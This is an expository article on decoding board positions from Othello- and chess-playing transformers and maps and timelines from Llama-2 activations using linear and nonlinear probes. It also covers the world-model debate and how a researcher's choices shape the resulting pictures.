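# Board positions and maps drawn from the internal states of language models

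## World models, Othello and how activations become pictures

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next item in a sequence. The item is usually a word or part of a word, but researchers have also built small models that predict moves in board games. Since 2022, several groups have trained simple decoders on the numbers these networks compute internally and drawn the decoders' output. Some drawings show the position in a game of Othello, decoded from a network whose only input was a list of moves. Others, decoded from networks trained on text, show place names as dots that roughly form the shapes of the continents, or the names of historical figures arranged by date.

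These pictures became evidence in a dispute about what a network can learn from predicting the next item. One view is that it learns surface statistics, meaning correlations within the sequence that need not reflect the process behind it. The other is that it develops a world model, which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. For a game transcript, that process consists of the board and the rules; for a travel guide, it includes geography. Either view can explain fluent output, at least on familiar inputs, so researchers began to examine the networks' internal states. The question is still open, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has separate headings for the evidence for world models and the evidence against them.

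### The dispute before 2022

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued on philosophical grounds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues analysed the limits of learning from text alone mathematically. Neither argument is about board positions, since a network might track every disc without any notion of what it is to play a game. Kenneth Li, first author of the Othello study, conceded this in a 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, where he declined to say whether such a system "understands" anything. A picture of an internal state can be used to answer only the narrower objection that good performance comes from memorised correlations, which may fail on inputs unlike the training data.

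The evidence on the other side was thin and came from simple domains. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that activations in the language model BERT correspond geometrically to a standard three-dimensional colour space. The same year, Belinda Li and colleagues found at least weak traces of a small simulated world in models they had fine-tuned on synthetic text.

The closest precedent comes from chess. For *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a model from scratch on up to 200,000 games in a notation that gives only the start and end square of each move. For example, "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. This notation makes it easy to test whether the model tracks the board. The experimenter enters the moves so far, adds the start square f1, and reads the model's next output as a prediction of where that piece can go.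 If the piece is a bishop and the model outputs g1, it has probably failed to track the type of piece, since bishops move only diagonally. If it outputs g2 while another piece occupies that square, it may have failed to track the blocking piece.

Toshniwal and colleagues tested the model on positions more than 50 moves into games absent from the training data. Its top answer was a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece that moved next in the real game, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could legally have moved. With only 15,000 training games, accuracy for the piece that actually moved fell to 74.0%. They also trained a variant in which a letter for the piece type occasionally preceded a move. When prompted with a piece type, such as N for knight, this variant almost always named a square from which a piece of that type could move.

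This behavioural evidence strongly suggests that the model tracks pieces, but it doesn't show how. The model could produce legal moves from a stored position or from a collection of rules of thumb that usually agree with one. Toshniwal and colleagues chose not to train a classifier on the network's internals, partly because a complex classifier can affect the conclusions. They therefore left the form of any internal board unexamined, and Li and colleagues started from that question. Researchers have continued to use chess as a test. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains models to output the complete game state after every move, which measures how well an architecture can track a board when its training includes the answers. It doesn't test whether a board emerges from next-move prediction alone.

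Li's essay for The Gradient presents the problem as a parable. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves but never sees the board. After many visits it starts to call out moves of its own, nearly all legal. The friends cannot tell from the calls alone whether it is stringing together familiar sequences or following the game. Then one friend, while cleaning the windowsill, finds two kinds of birdseed laid out like the last game they played. At the next visit the other friend distracts the crow and rearranges some of the seeds, and the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

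The parable makes the method look easier than it is, because anyone who knows Othello could recognise the seeds as a board. A network's internal numbers do not visibly resemble one, so researchers have to train a second system, using correctly labelled boards, to turn them into a position.

### Tokens, layers and probes

All the networks discussed here are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer takes its input as tokens, which in English text are words or parts of words. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained only on Othello move sequences, uses the names of squares as tokens. It has 60 of them, because four of the board's 64 squares are full before play begins. A4 is the 4th token and H6 the 58th. The model starts with a random vector for each token, so its design doesn't encode the fact that C4 is directly below B4.

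The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, eight in Othello-GPT. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes the vector at each token separately. Each part adds its result to what is already there. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, slightly simplified:

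x_mid = x + Σ heads(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running vector x is the residual stream. In Othello-GPT it holds 512 numbers for each move, and after the last layer a final matrix converts it into a score for each of the 60 squares. An activation is the list of numbers at one token and one layer, so a game of 20 moves produces a 20 by 8 grid of activations. Attention only runs backwards, so the activation at the latest move can depend on the whole game up to that point.

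A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from an activation while the transformer stays fixed. A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), which means it takes one weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer before that step, so it can do more computation of its own.

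The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) why the extra power of a nonlinear probe is a problem. Suppose the activations contain no board, only a compressed copy of the move list. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could unpack the list and work out the position, since it is trained on the right answers, and the resulting picture would show what the probe had learned about Othello. A linear probe is too weak to do this, so its success is better evidence that the network itself computed the board position.

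### Othello and a running example

In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board, and Black goes first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, each move must outflank at least one opposing disc. A player does this by enclosing an unbroken straight row of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own colour, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The player then flips all the outflanked discs to their own colour. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits the turn, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

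Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. At the start D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. (The federation's own sample game has the colours the other way round, and hence different opening moves.) Suppose Black plays C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between C5 and E5 and flips to black. The middle of the board changes as follows, with B for black, W for white and a dot for an empty square:

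```
   Start              After C5
   3 4 5 6            3 4 5 6
C  . . . .         C  . . B .
D  . B W .         D  . B B .
E  . W B .         E  . W B .
F  . . . .         F  . . . .
```

White has one disc left, on E4, so every legal reply has to line up with it. The only legal replies are C4, which outflanks D4; C6, which outflanks D5 along the diagonal; and E6, which outflanks E5.

At this stage the transcript is the single token C5. It doesn't record who moved or that the disc on D5 changed colour. The list of moves shows almost directly which squares are occupied, because a square fills when its name appears and never empties again. Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the input is enough to compute this. A decoded board is interesting because of its colours, which are harder to work out. Finding the colour of D5 thirty moves later requires applying the flipping rule repeatedly,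 or some substitute for doing so.

### From an activation to a board

To make a board picture, researchers first collect training data for the probe. They run a partial game through Othello-GPT and save one layer's activation at the latest move. They then replay the same moves in an Othello program to find what each square contains, which gives 64 correct labels for that activation vector. They repeat this for many games. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data for testing. Nanda and colleagues used 3.5 million games for training, although their probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples.

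The probe consists of 64 three-way classifiers, one for each square, that all take the same vector as input. The linear version has 512 × 64 × 3, or 98,304, weights. For a new game, the classifiers return three probabilities per square, and the drawing program colours each square by its most likely class. After the opening move C5, a perfect probe would label C5, D5, E5 and D4 black, E4 white, and the other 59 squares empty.

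People supply much of the picture, including the grid. They decide to predict the contents of 64 squares, with three possibilities for each, and the Othello program provides the correct answers. The drawing program then places the 29th classifier's output in row D, column 5, because a person programmed it to. Even a probe with worthless outputs would therefore produce something that looks like an Othello board, with discs in the wrong places. The only finding is how many squares the probe gets right on games it wasn't trained on.

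Researchers also choose how to name the classes. Li and colleagues used an absolute encoding, labelling each square black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues later used a relative one, in which a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. With White to move after C5, the disc on E4 is "mine". Once White has replied, it becomes "yours", although its colour has not changed. The program can translate either set of labels back into black and white discs, so a reader cannot tell from the picture which set was used.

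### From place names to a map

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) makes maps in a similar way, but with a regression in place of the classifiers. Gurnee and Tegmark collected 39,585 names of places around the world, such as Los Angeles, St. Peter's Basilica and the Caspian Sea, from a database derived from Wikipedia, leaving out obscure places. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and saved the residual stream at the name's last token. The last token matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Los Angeles" only the activation at "Angeles" can reflect the whole name.

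Next they fitted a ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A has one row of activations per place, and Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise. For the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, the regression has 8,192 weights for each coordinate. Applying the weights to a place held out of the fitting gives two numbers, which are plotted as a dot. Gurnee and Tegmark's printed map uses layer 50 of the same model and shows only held-out places. A timeline needs only one number per item, such as the year a historical figure died.

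Here, too, people supply the answers during training, this time as real coordinates. These labels also fix the axes, so north is at the top because the regression learned to predict latitude. Unlike the squares of the board, each dot can land anywhere, including the middle of the Atlantic, so a recognisable Africa carries information that a recognisable 8×8 grid does not. The map doesn't show whether the model uses any of this information to produce text, and Gurnee and Tegmark say explicitly that an accurate probe does not imply that it does.

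### Choices that change how a picture looks

Drawing only the most likely class for each square hides the probe's uncertainty. If a probe gave D5 a probability of 0.40 for black, 0.35 for white and 0.25 for empty, the program would draw the same solid black disc as it would if the probability of black were 0.99. Li and colleagues avoided this in one of their figures by varying the strength of the colour on each square with the probe's confidence.

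Maps leave more room for this kind of help. Colouring each dot by the place's true continent is natural and useful, because readers can then see where a stray dot came from. But the colours come from the reference data, so two continents whose dots overlapped badly would still look like two continents in red and blue, whereas plain black dots would merge into one cloud. Printing a coastline underneath has a similar effect, because readers take the outline for part of the result.

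Li and colleagues reduced the weight vectors of their 64 probes to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and drew lines between the points for neighbouring squares. The result resembles a bent grid. The positions of the points come from the probes, but the researchers added the lines from their own knowledge of the board. Even probes on an untrained network gave a jumbled version of the grid.

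Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a 500-kilometre error is far more serious for a city on the East Coast of the United States than for one in Siberia. On a world map 15 centimetres wide, 500 kilometres at the equator is a little under two millimetres, about the width of a large dot.

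## Game boards read out of models trained on moves

### Training Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University trained two copies of Othello-GPT, each with eight attention heads per layer. They trained one on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones. They trained the other on championship games between people, taken from two online collections of 7,605 and 132,921 games. The training did not reward winning, and the synthetic games contain no strategy to imitate.

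Li and colleagues tested the models on unseen games, checking after each move whether the most probable next move was legal. It was illegal 0.01% of the time for the model trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

These figures count only the model's first choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the synthetic model assigns to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. The total stays low but grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A program that sampled moves from the model's probabilities would therefore occasionally play an illegal move, even though the model's first choice is almost always legal.

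There are far too many Othello games to memorise, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. They trained a new model on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. On test sequences that the model had never seen, its top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time. Recall of whole transcripts can't explain that result. The result is weaker evidence that the model can handle new positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the test positions may have occurred in the training games. The four openings are also mirror images or rotations of one another, although nothing in the model's design encodes that symmetry.

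### The first probes

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. They compared the linear probe softmax(Wx) with a nonlinear one:

softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The matrix W₂ turns the activation x into intermediate values, the hidden units, and W₁ turns those into scores for the three classes.

On the synthetic model, the linear probe's lowest error was 20.4%, at layer 3. The nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3% at layer 1 to 1.7% at layer 7, then rose to 4.6% at the last layer. On the championship model, the lowest errors were 23.6% for linear probes and 9.4% for nonlinear ones. Repeating the training with 100 random seeds barely changed any of these figures.

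The linear probe's error of 20.4% means about 13 wrong squares per board, so its picture would be badly wrong in the middle of a game. The nonlinear probe's error of 1.7% means about one wrong square, so its picture could usually be mistaken for the real position.

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's board was "nonlinear in an essential way". But a nonlinear probe may work out the board itself instead of reading it from the model, and theirs did better the more hidden units it had. On the other hand, the probe's hidden layer barely helped on an untrained network, which suggests that the probe depended on something the model had learned.

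### Why black and white are hard to read

Neel Nanda thought it more likely that the model stored some simpler feature linearly and that the nonlinear probe computed the colours from it. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

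The clue came from individual neurons. Some of them were active on every other move, and whether they fired on odd or even moves changed from game to game. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on a diagonal neighbour when the move number was odd, and to the same pair with the colours swapped when it was even. Such a neuron makes little sense in terms of black and white. It makes sense if it tracks which discs belong to the player about to move. The model has to predict moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once each disc counts as "mine" or "theirs". (Nanda and colleagues write "yours" for "theirs".)

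The opening move C5 shows how this affects a black/white probe. After C5 it is White's turn, so the disc on D5, which has just turned black, is "theirs". If White replies C4, which flips D4 but not D5, it is Black's turn and D5 becomes "mine", although it is still black. When turns alternate normally, a disc's relative label changes after every move unless the move flips that disc.

To recover the colour, a probe must therefore combine the relative label with whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m and t agree. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum, so its score in favour of black has the form am + bt + c:

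| To move | Relative label | Colour | Linear score for black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black | a + b + c |
| White | theirs | black | −a − b + c |
| Black | theirs | white | −a + b + c |
| White | mine | white | a − b + c |

A correct probe must give positive scores in the two black rows and negative scores in the two white rows. But the scores in each pair add up to 2c, which can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", and it is the standard example of a pattern that a linear classifier cannot learn.

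If the four cases are equally common, the best fit gives no weight to m or t, and the probe does no better than chance on colour. It can still separate empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that classified all of those and half of the others correctly would score about 76%. Actual linear black/white probes score between 75% and 80%.

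A probe with a hidden layer can recover the colour, and two hidden units are enough for one disc: ReLU(m + t) and ReLU(−m − t) add up to 2 if the disc is black and 0 if it is white. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes learned something like this. A simpler check is to train a linear probe only on odd moves, where the same player is always to move and each relative label therefore always corresponds to the same colour. Nanda found that such a probe is nearly perfect, and that it works reasonably well on even moves with its answers swapped.

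### One change of labels

Nanda and colleagues tested the idea systematically on the model Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic games. They kept the linear probe but swapped the two colour labels on every other move. On 1,000 held-out games, the best probe with swapped labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly, against 75.0% for the best linear black/white probe and 98.7% for the best nonlinear one. That is about one wrong square in every four boards, compared with 16 per board for the linear black/white probe.

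Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast in an eight-layer model they trained themselves. The table shows the percentage of squares labelled correctly by each of their linear probes and each of the earlier nonlinear ones.

| Layer | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Linear, black/white/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) | Linear, mine/theirs/empty (Hazineh and colleagues) |
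|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The results in the linear black/white column barely change from layer to layer, so that column alone could reasonably suggest that later layers add nothing to the model's representation of the board. With relative labels, the results improve steadily over the first six layers.

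Whether a board appears at all can thus depend on the labels the researcher chooses. The two linear columns use the same activations, games and kind of probe, and the relabelling adds no information about the position. A failed probe therefore shows only that a particular property is hard to read in a particular way. Li and colleagues' measurements were correct, but they did not support the conclusion that the board itself was nonlinear.

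Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of black and white as a case of "projecting our preconceptions". In their thought experiment, a network computes the gravitational force between two bodies. Because the force depends on the square of the distance between them, the network might contain a neuron equal to the squared distance. A linear probe would recover squared distance perfectly from that neuron but would do poorly at recovering distance. Whether the network represents distance "linearly" then depends on which quantity one considers natural.

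The decoded board has 64 squares with three possible states each, which matches how a human player sees the game. But most people see the discs as black and white, and the linear probes failed with those labels. Researchers had to study the neurons before they found the labels that worked. This complicates the claim in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that the decoded board is intelligible because it matches the game's structure as a human player sees it.

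The relative labels are unlikely to fit by accident, though this can happen when someone tries enough labels. They came from the behaviour of neurons and the symmetry of the rules, and they worked on held-out games. Adding the probe's directions to the activations also changes the model's moves as expected.

### Other properties in the same activations

Once they had the right point of view, Nanda and colleagues could also train a linear probe to pick out the squares that had just flipped, which after C5 means only D5. Few squares flip on any move, so a probe that labelled every square "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore reported the F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The score rose from 75 in the earliest layer to 97 in the sixth. This was unexpected because the model processes all the moves in parallel, with only eight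 layers for games of up to 60 moves, whereas a person would update the board one move at a time.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test of whether the model contains a second copy of the board in some other direction. The researchers trained a probe for each square at layer 5 on 50,000 games, and it scored 99.4% on 10,000 others. They then deleted the two directions the probe used for each square from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. It scored 33%, the level of a random choice among three labels. (This figure probably gives the three classes equal weight, because always answering "empty" would otherwise score higher on an average board.) The result suggests that there is no spare linear copy at that layer, but it doesn't rule out a nonlinear one.

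Cao and colleagues looked for the rules as well as the position. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds (the examples are for White to move after C5): a disc on an occupied square (D4), a disc on an empty square that outflanks nothing (A1), and a move that would be legal if it were the other player's turn (F4). Linear probes on the layer-5 activations separated legal from illegal moves and also told the three kinds apart. The probe directions for "legal" and "illegal" were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83 (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite).

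They also tried to detect illegal moves without any labels, by measuring how much the activation changes from one step of the game to the next. After an illegal move, it tends to change less than is usual for that stage of the game. A score based on this difference ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The best of several methods for breaking activations into separate features raised this to about 75%. The method is a poor detector because the scores of legal and illegal moves still overlap heavily, but its result does not depend on anyone having chosen the right labels for the board.

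### One layer is enough for a picture

Hazineh and colleagues trained models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer on more than 20 million random games. The smallest model, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, while the larger models exceeded 99%.

A linear probe could read the board even from one-layer models. At the first layer, probes classified roughly 90% of squares correctly, or about six mistakes per board, whether the model had one, four or eight layers. Some attention heads in these models attend only to one player's moves. The model could use these heads to track who placed each disc, but not whether it has flipped since.

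The small models also show that a model can contain a readable board without using it to predict moves. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board in the one-layer models, the next-move predictions did not follow the edits. A model with four layers and one head responded to edits much like the full-sized one, although pictures of its board would look broadly like those from the one-layer models.

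### Chess, with human games

Nanda's linear method had worked on the model trained on synthetic games but gave poor results on the one trained on human games. This left open whether such boards appear only after training on huge numbers of random games. Adam Karvonen suspected that the championship set was too small and turned to chess, for which billions of human games are available. His *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) used 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as the larger Othello collection.

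The models had 8 and 16 layers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, and read the games one character at a time in ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This is harder to decode than a list of Othello squares. "Nf3" gives the kind of piece and its destination but not its starting square, so working out which square is now empty requires knowing where the knights were. The 8-layer model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8%. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which Karvonen rates at about 1300 on the standard Elo scale of chess strength, they scored 46% and 64% respectively. In a sample of 100 of the model's games, every game had diverged from those in the training data by the tenth turn.

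The probe has the same form as in Othello, but with 13 classes per square, one for empty and 12 for the six kinds of piece in each colour. Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in treating pieces as "mine" or "theirs", by training one set of 64 probes on White's moves and another on Black's. Karvonen trained each set on 10,000 games outside the model's training data and tested it on 10,000 more. The best probes labelled 99.1% of squares correctly for the smaller model and 99.6% for the larger, compared with about 75% for untrained networks. The best probes also did well on rare pieces, with F1 scores of at least 0.97 out of 1 for every kind.

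The board read out of the smaller model was most accurate at layer 6. The larger model's board didn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12, although one might have expected the model to compute the board just as early and use the extra layers to choose a move.

Karvonen published the results as heat maps, one for each kind of piece, which colour every square by the logarithm of the probability that the piece is there. In one version, all squares with values below −2, a probability of about 14%, have the same background colour, so the pieces stand out sharply. The version with the full range of values is blurrier but contains more information, such as the very low probabilities that the probe for the black king gives to White's side of the board.

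Human games also have properties that random games lack, such as the players' skill. Karvonen trained a probe to tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% on an untrained one. An earlier probe that predicted the exact rating had an average error of 150 points. The same probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215, because most players in the data have similar ratings.

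The chess results show that a board can be read out of a model even if the model wasn't trained on random play. They don't prove that human Othello games worked poorly because there were too few of them, since Karvonen changed both the game and the number of games.

### Seven architectures and a shared space

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, provide a better comparison of the two kinds of Othello data. They trained seven models, from the small GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same two collections. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. A GPT-2 trained from scratch chose illegal moves 5.6% of the time when trained on the championship games, and 13.6% of the time when trained on 200,000 synthetic games, which is more than the whole championship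 collection. Each model was tested on the same kind of games it was trained on, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that the championship model's higher error in Li and colleagues' study came from having less data rather than from the human style of play.

When Yuan and Søgaard had the models predict two moves in a row, the error after training on the full synthetic dataset rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than the same architectures trained from scratch.

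Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, so they compared the models with one another. They took the last-layer activations F₁ and F₂ of two models for the same partial games and looked for the matrix W that minimises

‖WF₁ − F₂‖

They then measured how similar the mapped activations were. In one version they matched the two models' activations move by move, and in the other they used no matched pairs. Cosine similarities ranged from about 0.69 to 0.97, which they regard as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

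That is hard to accept. The comparison never decodes a board, and two models could have similar activations because both record how many moves players have made, or which squares those moves filled. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games. With that many synthetic games, their top choices were still illegal 27% to 38% of the time, so what they shared was not a reliable grasp of the rules. Yuan and Søgaard also don't give a similarity for unrelated activations after the same fitting, which could be well above zero because the fitting itself makes the two sets more similar.

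### The same probe under different rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) include such a control in *MetaOthello*. They invented variants of Othello and trained models with the original Othello-GPT design on 20 million games of one variant or 40 million games from two. One variant flips only the two outermost discs in an outflanked row. Another removes outflanked discs from the board and has a different starting position and a different test for legal moves. A third is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. Linear probes with the labels mine, theirs and empty worked for every variant.

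Chawla and colleagues compared the probes for standard Othello and the variant in the models trained on two games. For the variant with the modified flipping rule, the two sets of weights were nearly the same in many layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. For the variant with scrambled names, the similarity was about 0.03, no better than chance, but fitting a single rotation to one set of weights in each layer raised it to 0.98. The same fitting raised the similarity of random weights to only 0.68, so it doesn't fully explain the 0.98.

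They then fit one rotation for the model's activations as a whole. When they gave the model a standard game and rotated its activations at any layer except the last, it predicted the right moves in scrambled notation almost perfectly. The two boards therefore have the same internal arrangement, although the model learned them from different tokens.

Under two sets of rules, the same list of moves can also lead to two different positions, and a researcher can draw a complete board for either one by choosing the probe. For the variant that removes discs, sequences legal under both sets of rules become extremely rare after about a dozen moves. On such sequences, the layer-5 probe for standard Othello was about 99% accurate, and the probe for the variant was about 67% accurate.

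### Separating squares from colours

An ordinary linear probe treats "mine on D5" and "mine on E5" as unrelated. It has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and label, and nothing in its design connects them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each of the 64 squares and one vector f for each of the three labels. It converts the activation x into a matrix B and computes

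score(square, label) = rᵀ B f

The readout determines whether D5 is "theirs" by combining the vector for D5, the vector for "theirs" and the matrix for the current position. The D5 vector stays the same whatever is on the square, and all squares share one vector for "theirs".

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe was 99% accurate at layer 7. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. To check whether any compression would have done as well, Lee and colleagues shrank the ordinary probe to about the same size with a standard method that keeps its most important directions, and its accuracy fell to 85%. The directions are therefore related in the particular way the new probe assumes, rather than merely containing redundant numbers.

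The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, although the probe has no information about which squares are adjacent. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board, and most of the others belong to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. Lee and colleagues also predicted how similar two square vectors are from the number of rows and columns between the squares. This explained 54% of the variation (R² = 0.54), compared with 24% for a probe trained on artificial codes of the same positions instead of the model's activations, and 3% for one trained on boards with random colours. The way discs are distributed in real games therefore accounts for some of the geometry, but less than half.

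Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself builds its board from separate squares and colours. With 64 numbers per square, their probe can be the ordinary linear probe written in another form, so only the compressed version provides new information. They also note that the method works only if the researcher knows in advance what structure to look for.

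## Maps and timelines read out of language models

A list of Othello moves is enough to work out the board, but the name "Los Angeles" does not give the city's latitude. If a probe recovers the latitude from a language model's activations, the information must come from the model's training text or from clues in the name. A decoded map is therefore evidence about stored facts, whereas a decoded board is evidence that a model keeps track of a changing position.

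### Six datasets and one formula

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled two more sets of places and three sets of dated items besides their collection of world places. The table gives R² on held-out items for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models (7 and 70 billion parameters), at a layer 60% of the way through each network.

| Dataset | Items | Probe predicts | R², 7B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
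| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines come from the New York Times between 2010 and 2020. The New York City places include schools, churches and public housing, most of them obscure.

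The ridge regression behind every score has an exact solution:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

As before, A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, picking the value that gave the best predictions of each training item from the others.

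They also tried to keep answers from leaking into the test. About a quarter of the world places had a state or province at the end of the name, such as "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would have read the activation at "Iowa", so they rewrote the name as "Iowa's Dallas County". This helps only partly, because attention can still carry "Iowa" forward to the last token. They put all works by one creator in either the training data or the test data, and did the same for buildings in one complex, such as a university. The world places come from English Wikipedia and lean towards English-speaking countries, with an unusual number of British railway stations.

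### Scores and pictures

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes at every layer of three Llama-2 models and six Pythia models, the latter with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was higher for larger models, and much higher for Llama-2 than for Pythia, probably because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. In 2021, Bastien Liétard and colleagues had found only "limited" geographic information in language models, but their largest model had 345 million parameters.

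R² measures error relative to how spread out the places are, so a score of 0.91 can still leave large errors in distance. If the longitudes in a dataset had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be about 21 degrees, or 2,300 kilometres at the equator, which is good enough to put most places on the right continent. For places within one country, the same score would mean a much smaller error in kilometres.

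The US map colours places by their true state, just as the world map colours them by continent, and adds a large dot at the median of each state's predictions. The large dots make the map easier to read but also make it look more accurate, because a median can be in the right place even when the individual predictions are widely scattered. In the timelines, each dot is one held-out person, work or headline, placed by projecting its activation onto the direction the probe learned for time.

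Gurnee and Tegmark also report a proximity error, which adjusts for how crowded each region is. For Boston, it is the share of the probe's predictions for all the test places that land closer to the real Boston than the prediction for Boston does. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. An error of a given number of kilometres therefore raises the proximity error more in New England, where many other predictions may land closer, than in Siberia.

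Averaged over countries, the proximity error on the world dataset was 0.071 for both the 7-billion and the 70-billion model, although the larger model had the higher R². The larger model was therefore little better at ordering places within a neighbourhood. In New York City, however, the error fell from 0.331 to 0.262 with the larger model. A drawback of the measure is that it depends on which other places are in the dataset, so adding a few hundred railway stations to a region would change the scores of the towns around them.

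### Checks on the first maps

The first check showed that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, is enough to read out space and time. Replacing it with a probe that had 256 hidden units never raised R² by more than 0.02, and lowered it in half of the 18 comparisons. In Othello, by contrast, a probe for black and white discs needed a hidden layer to work well.

Gurnee and Tegmark then varied the text around each name. Asking for the latitude and longitude, or mentioning that a place was in New York City, made little or no difference. Writing the names in capitals lowered the scores, and putting ten random tokens in front lowered them further, which surprised the researchers. The activation at a name evidently depends on the surrounding text as well as the name. For headlines, probing a full stop added at the end worked better than probing the last word, perhaps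 because the model gathers information about a sentence there.

A latitude probe might also combine one direction for the latitude of cities with a separate one for the latitude of lakes. To test this, the researchers left one type of item at a time out of the probe's training data. For the largest model, the average proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. It rose much more, from 0.159 to 0.271, for songs, films and books. The predicted order of these works stayed largely correct, so the probe probably erred mainly by shifting a whole type earlier or later.

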